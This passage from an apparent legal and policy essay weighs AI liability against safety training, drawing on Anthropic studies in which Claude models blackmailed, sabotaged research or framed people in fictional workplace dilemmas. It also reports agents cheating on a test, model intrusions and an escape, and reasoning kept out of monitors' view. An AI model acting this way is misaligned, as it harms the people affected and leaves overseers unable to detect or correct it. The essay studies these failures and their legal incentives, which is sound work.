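In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran more controlled experiments on whether safety training carries over. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved in fictional workplace dilemmas, where an AI system could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The amounts of material are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

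| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

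The last two versions did equally well on the test but differed on a separate audit that looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test. The version trained by giving advice did best on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that giving advice taught the model why some actions are wrong, whereas the test-like dilemmas mostly taught it to recognise a particular trap. The quality of the reasoning also mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

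Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on imitation dilemmas, and its blackmail rate on the test fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

Suppose a family sues over a chatbot's replies to a suicidal teenager, and the developer trains the model on thousands of similar conversations. This may improve the replies enough to prevent the next lawsuit but leave other dangers unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour arose because almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to act as an agent. A developer that responds to chatbot suits with more chat training could repeat the mistake.

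However, the advice conversations were also ordinary chats, and training on them did improve the model's behaviour as an agent. Work on a chatbot can therefore reduce a hidden danger if it teaches principles that apply elsewhere. This broader method also needed far less material than the imitation dilemmas, so a developer that cared only about the visible failure might choose it to save money. But a court would see the same 1 percent for either method, and a company that never ran the separate audit would not know whether its fix had also reduced the hidden danger.

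Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that even the better methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. This gap matters because the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were trying to cheat on a test.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about carry-over in general. He works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgement from inside a developer, but he doesn't support it with controlled comparisons like those in *Teaching Claude Why*. He also warns that monitoring, one of the most useful precautions against hidden failures, is becoming harder. OpenAI's new monitors read the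 reasoning that agents write down, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. These results are encouraging for repairing failures that people have already identified and measured, but they are weaker evidence that repairing one failure reduces another, because each agent worked on one failure at a time. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

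If AI can fix visible failures with little human effort, those fixes will take fewer engineers away from containing agents. But developers would also find it easier to fix only what the last plaintiff complained about.

None of these studies examined liability. They show what a developer can achieve by choosing how to train its model, and a lawsuit might lead it to choose either training that fixes only the punished failure or training that also reduces hidden ones. Weil's formula would reward the broader training, but existing law does not distinguish between the two.

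### Whether liability discourages testing

Because punitive damages usually depend on what senior people knew, a developer may prefer not to look for hidden dangers. In an invented example, a developer's agents have a one in five chance of having a serious weakness, which a $1 million test would reveal. The weakness would cause $100 million of harm. Because most victims would never sue, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million in compensation, plus $40 million if courts also awarded punitive damages. Removing the weakness would cost $30 million in delay.

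| When courts award punitive damages | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $2 million | $3 million | Does not test |
| If the developer knew of the weakness | $2 million | $7 million | Does not test |
| If it knew, or skipped a standard test | $10 million | $7 million | Tests and removes the weakness |
| The same, but never against a developer that tested and published the result | $10 million | $3 million | Tests, publishes and leaves the weakness in place |

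Testing for the weakness and removing it would cost $7 million on average and prevent $20 million of expected harm, so doing both would benefit society. If courts award punitive damages only when the developer knew of the weakness, those damages discourage testing. A developer that found the weakness would have to pay for the delay or risk $50 million in damages, while one that never looked would risk only $10 million. Punitive damages encourage testing if courts also treat skipping a standard test as reckless.

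The law already gives companies some reason to check for hazards. Under the definition that Hawaii's highest court adopted, a company that knows facts making a danger obvious cannot avoid punitive damages by declining to confirm it. After the July incident, a developer that ran similar tests without checking its containment would be taking a legal risk as well as a practical one. This rule does not help with a new kind of hazard, for which nobody has yet designed a standard test.

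### What companies have done with their findings

The most direct evidence that fear of liability can restrict research comes from Meta. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's legal exposure. She ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect that advice. Court filings that became public the next month described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta ended the project because it disliked the result, while Meta said the study's method was flawed.

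The lawyers' advice then became evidence, which should make other companies hesitate to follow similar advice. But outsiders don't find out about suppression that succeeds, so the known cases may give too hopeful a picture. A company can also avoid the problem by never writing anything down. As Nolan recounts, internal guidelines that Reuters obtained suggested Meta's chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. A company with no written guidelines would have had nothing to leak, and its chatbot might have behaved just as badly.

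OpenAI's conduct fits the theory less well. Two months after the Raines sued, it reported that its August model had responded acceptably in only 27 percent of a set of difficult mental health conversations. A plaintiff could use that figure to argue that the model was defective. It would be less useful for proving recklessness, because OpenAI created the test after releasing the model, so the score does not show what managers knew at the time of release. OpenAI also published the bad result together with a much better one, and companies may be far less willing to publish a weakness that they have not yet fixed.

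Anthropic disclosed its models' three intrusions, and Lindsey's team there now investigates such cases and publishes explanations of why the models misbehaved. These disclosures suggest that reputation, scientific interest and concern about safety can outweigh the fear of creating evidence. But the losses in those cases were apparently small, so they don't show that developers would stay as open if they faced large damages claims.

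### Rewarding companies that look

American evidence law protects part of a company's response to an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. California has a similar rule for negligence claims. If a developer improves a chatbot after a death, the family therefore cannot use the improvement to prove negligence. But many courts do not protect the investigation that led to the improvement, so a jury could still see a frank internal review of why an AI agent escaped.

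Legislatures could go further and limit punitive damages against a developer that had tested for the hazard, promptly reported the results to a regulator, and begun to fix it. Aviation has a similar arrangement for individual pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty from the federal regulator if they report an unintentional violation to a NASA database within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The arrangement works partly because pilots give up little by reporting and the regulator learns about dangers that would otherwise stay hidden.

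A developer has more to gain from abusing such a rule. As the last row of the table shows, protection for disclosure alone would let it publish a weakness and leave it in place, so the protection would have to depend on a repair within a reasonable time. Courts would need to decide what is reasonable when nobody knows how to fix the hazard and the only effective precaution may be not to release the model. A company could also send a regulator hundreds of trivial reports to obscure a serious one. Developers should still pay ordinary compensation, because victims suffer the same loss whether or not the company reported the danger.

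Rewarding a good test result is riskier still. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that a developer can train a model to behave almost perfectly on a known test without improving its behavior elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes the remaining problems harder to detect. If passing a published test limited punitive damages, developers would have a strong financial reason to train for that test. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. They would need access to the model and enough independence from the developer to give the model a failing grade.
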